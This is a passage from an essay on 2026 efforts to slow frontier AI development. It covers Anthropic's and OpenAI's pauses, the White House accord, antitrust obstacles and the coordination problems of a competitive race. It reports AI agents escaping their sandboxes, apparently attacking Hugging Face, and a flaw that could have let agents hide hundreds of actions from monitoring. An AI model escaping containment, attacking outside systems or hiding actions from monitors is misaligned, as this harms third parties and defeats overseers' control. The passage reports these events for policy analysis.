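| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a delay to its next model and asked for binding laws | At least six weeks |
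| 3 December | The White House and the same companies | Set dates for audits and controls | Mostly the cost of audits |

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), stated that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed it because it helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

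Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. OpenAI announced the move 29 days after it worked out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

The September pause began on the day of another escape and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production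 safeguards, but they had not verified this.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a general slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that recent events, including the use of AI to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face, had convinced him that safety work needed time to catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought that misaligned agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

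The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But Elon Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding products would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

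Governments did less. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

On 29 September the White House announced its accord with the companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The one-page accord asks for internal controls, a safety team, outside audits or evaluations and a board committee (IANS, *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap as reliance on tech firms*). It took another 65 days to set dates for these. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports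 that the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of December and "will aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reports that the start moved from November to January, and quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

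Critics doubt that the delay cost so much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that the company released new models on 22 September and 9 November. It accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic's October share prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

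### Was belief or competition the obstacle?

If Amodei's account is accurate, a belief did change at Anthropic, and the company then gave something up. That supports Finnveden's view. Some people think Amodei still underestimates the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* disputes his view that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks very small, and calls Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

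Trump's refusal is harder to interpret. He may doubt the danger, in which case more evidence might change his decision. Or he may believe there is some danger but think that losing to China would be worse, in which case he would also need assurance that China would slow down.

The companies' behaviour fits the competitive explanation better. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a race for market share and investors' money is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, and notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, also list competition, profit and Trump's opposition as obstacles. They report that OpenAI had put off selling shares to the public that year while it worked on safety. Anthropic listed its shares in November.

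By then, the leaders of several companies were asking for rules that would also bind their rivals. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Amodei suggested requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's leaders argued for shared limits on how capable AI may become. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws.

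Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply with rules that small ones can't. He has a point, since DuPont also had commercial reasons to support limits on CFCs. A company that asks for regulation therefore gives weaker evidence that it fears its technology than one that imposes a costly delay on itself.

The companies also faced a legal obstacle. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former American competition officials doubt that companies need an exemption to cooperate on safety. But a joint slowdown would require agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases, and the guidance that lets companies share information about cyber attacks does not clearly cover such agreements.

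A lack of international authority can also limit the response to a crisis, even when its cause is clear. Chatham House, a London think tank, compared the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and WannaCry, a 2017 cyber attack that infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. It found that WannaCry led the UK to centralise its response to cyber attacks but produced little international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction. Similarly, no international body could order AI companies to change their training in 2026, even though the companies admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations. Chatham House examined only three crises, so its conclusions about what makes reform possible are tentative.

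By late 2026, disbelief was probably no longer the main obstacle among the leaders of the largest AI companies, though it may still have been one in the White House. Each company also needed reason to believe that its rivals would slow down. Amodei's first proposal, to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, could help provide that reason. In the example with 20% danger, a company should race if it sees a 50% chance that its rival will slow down, but should slow down if it sees an 80% chance. A report from evaluators who had seen the rival's training schedule could raise the company's estimate from 50% to 80%.
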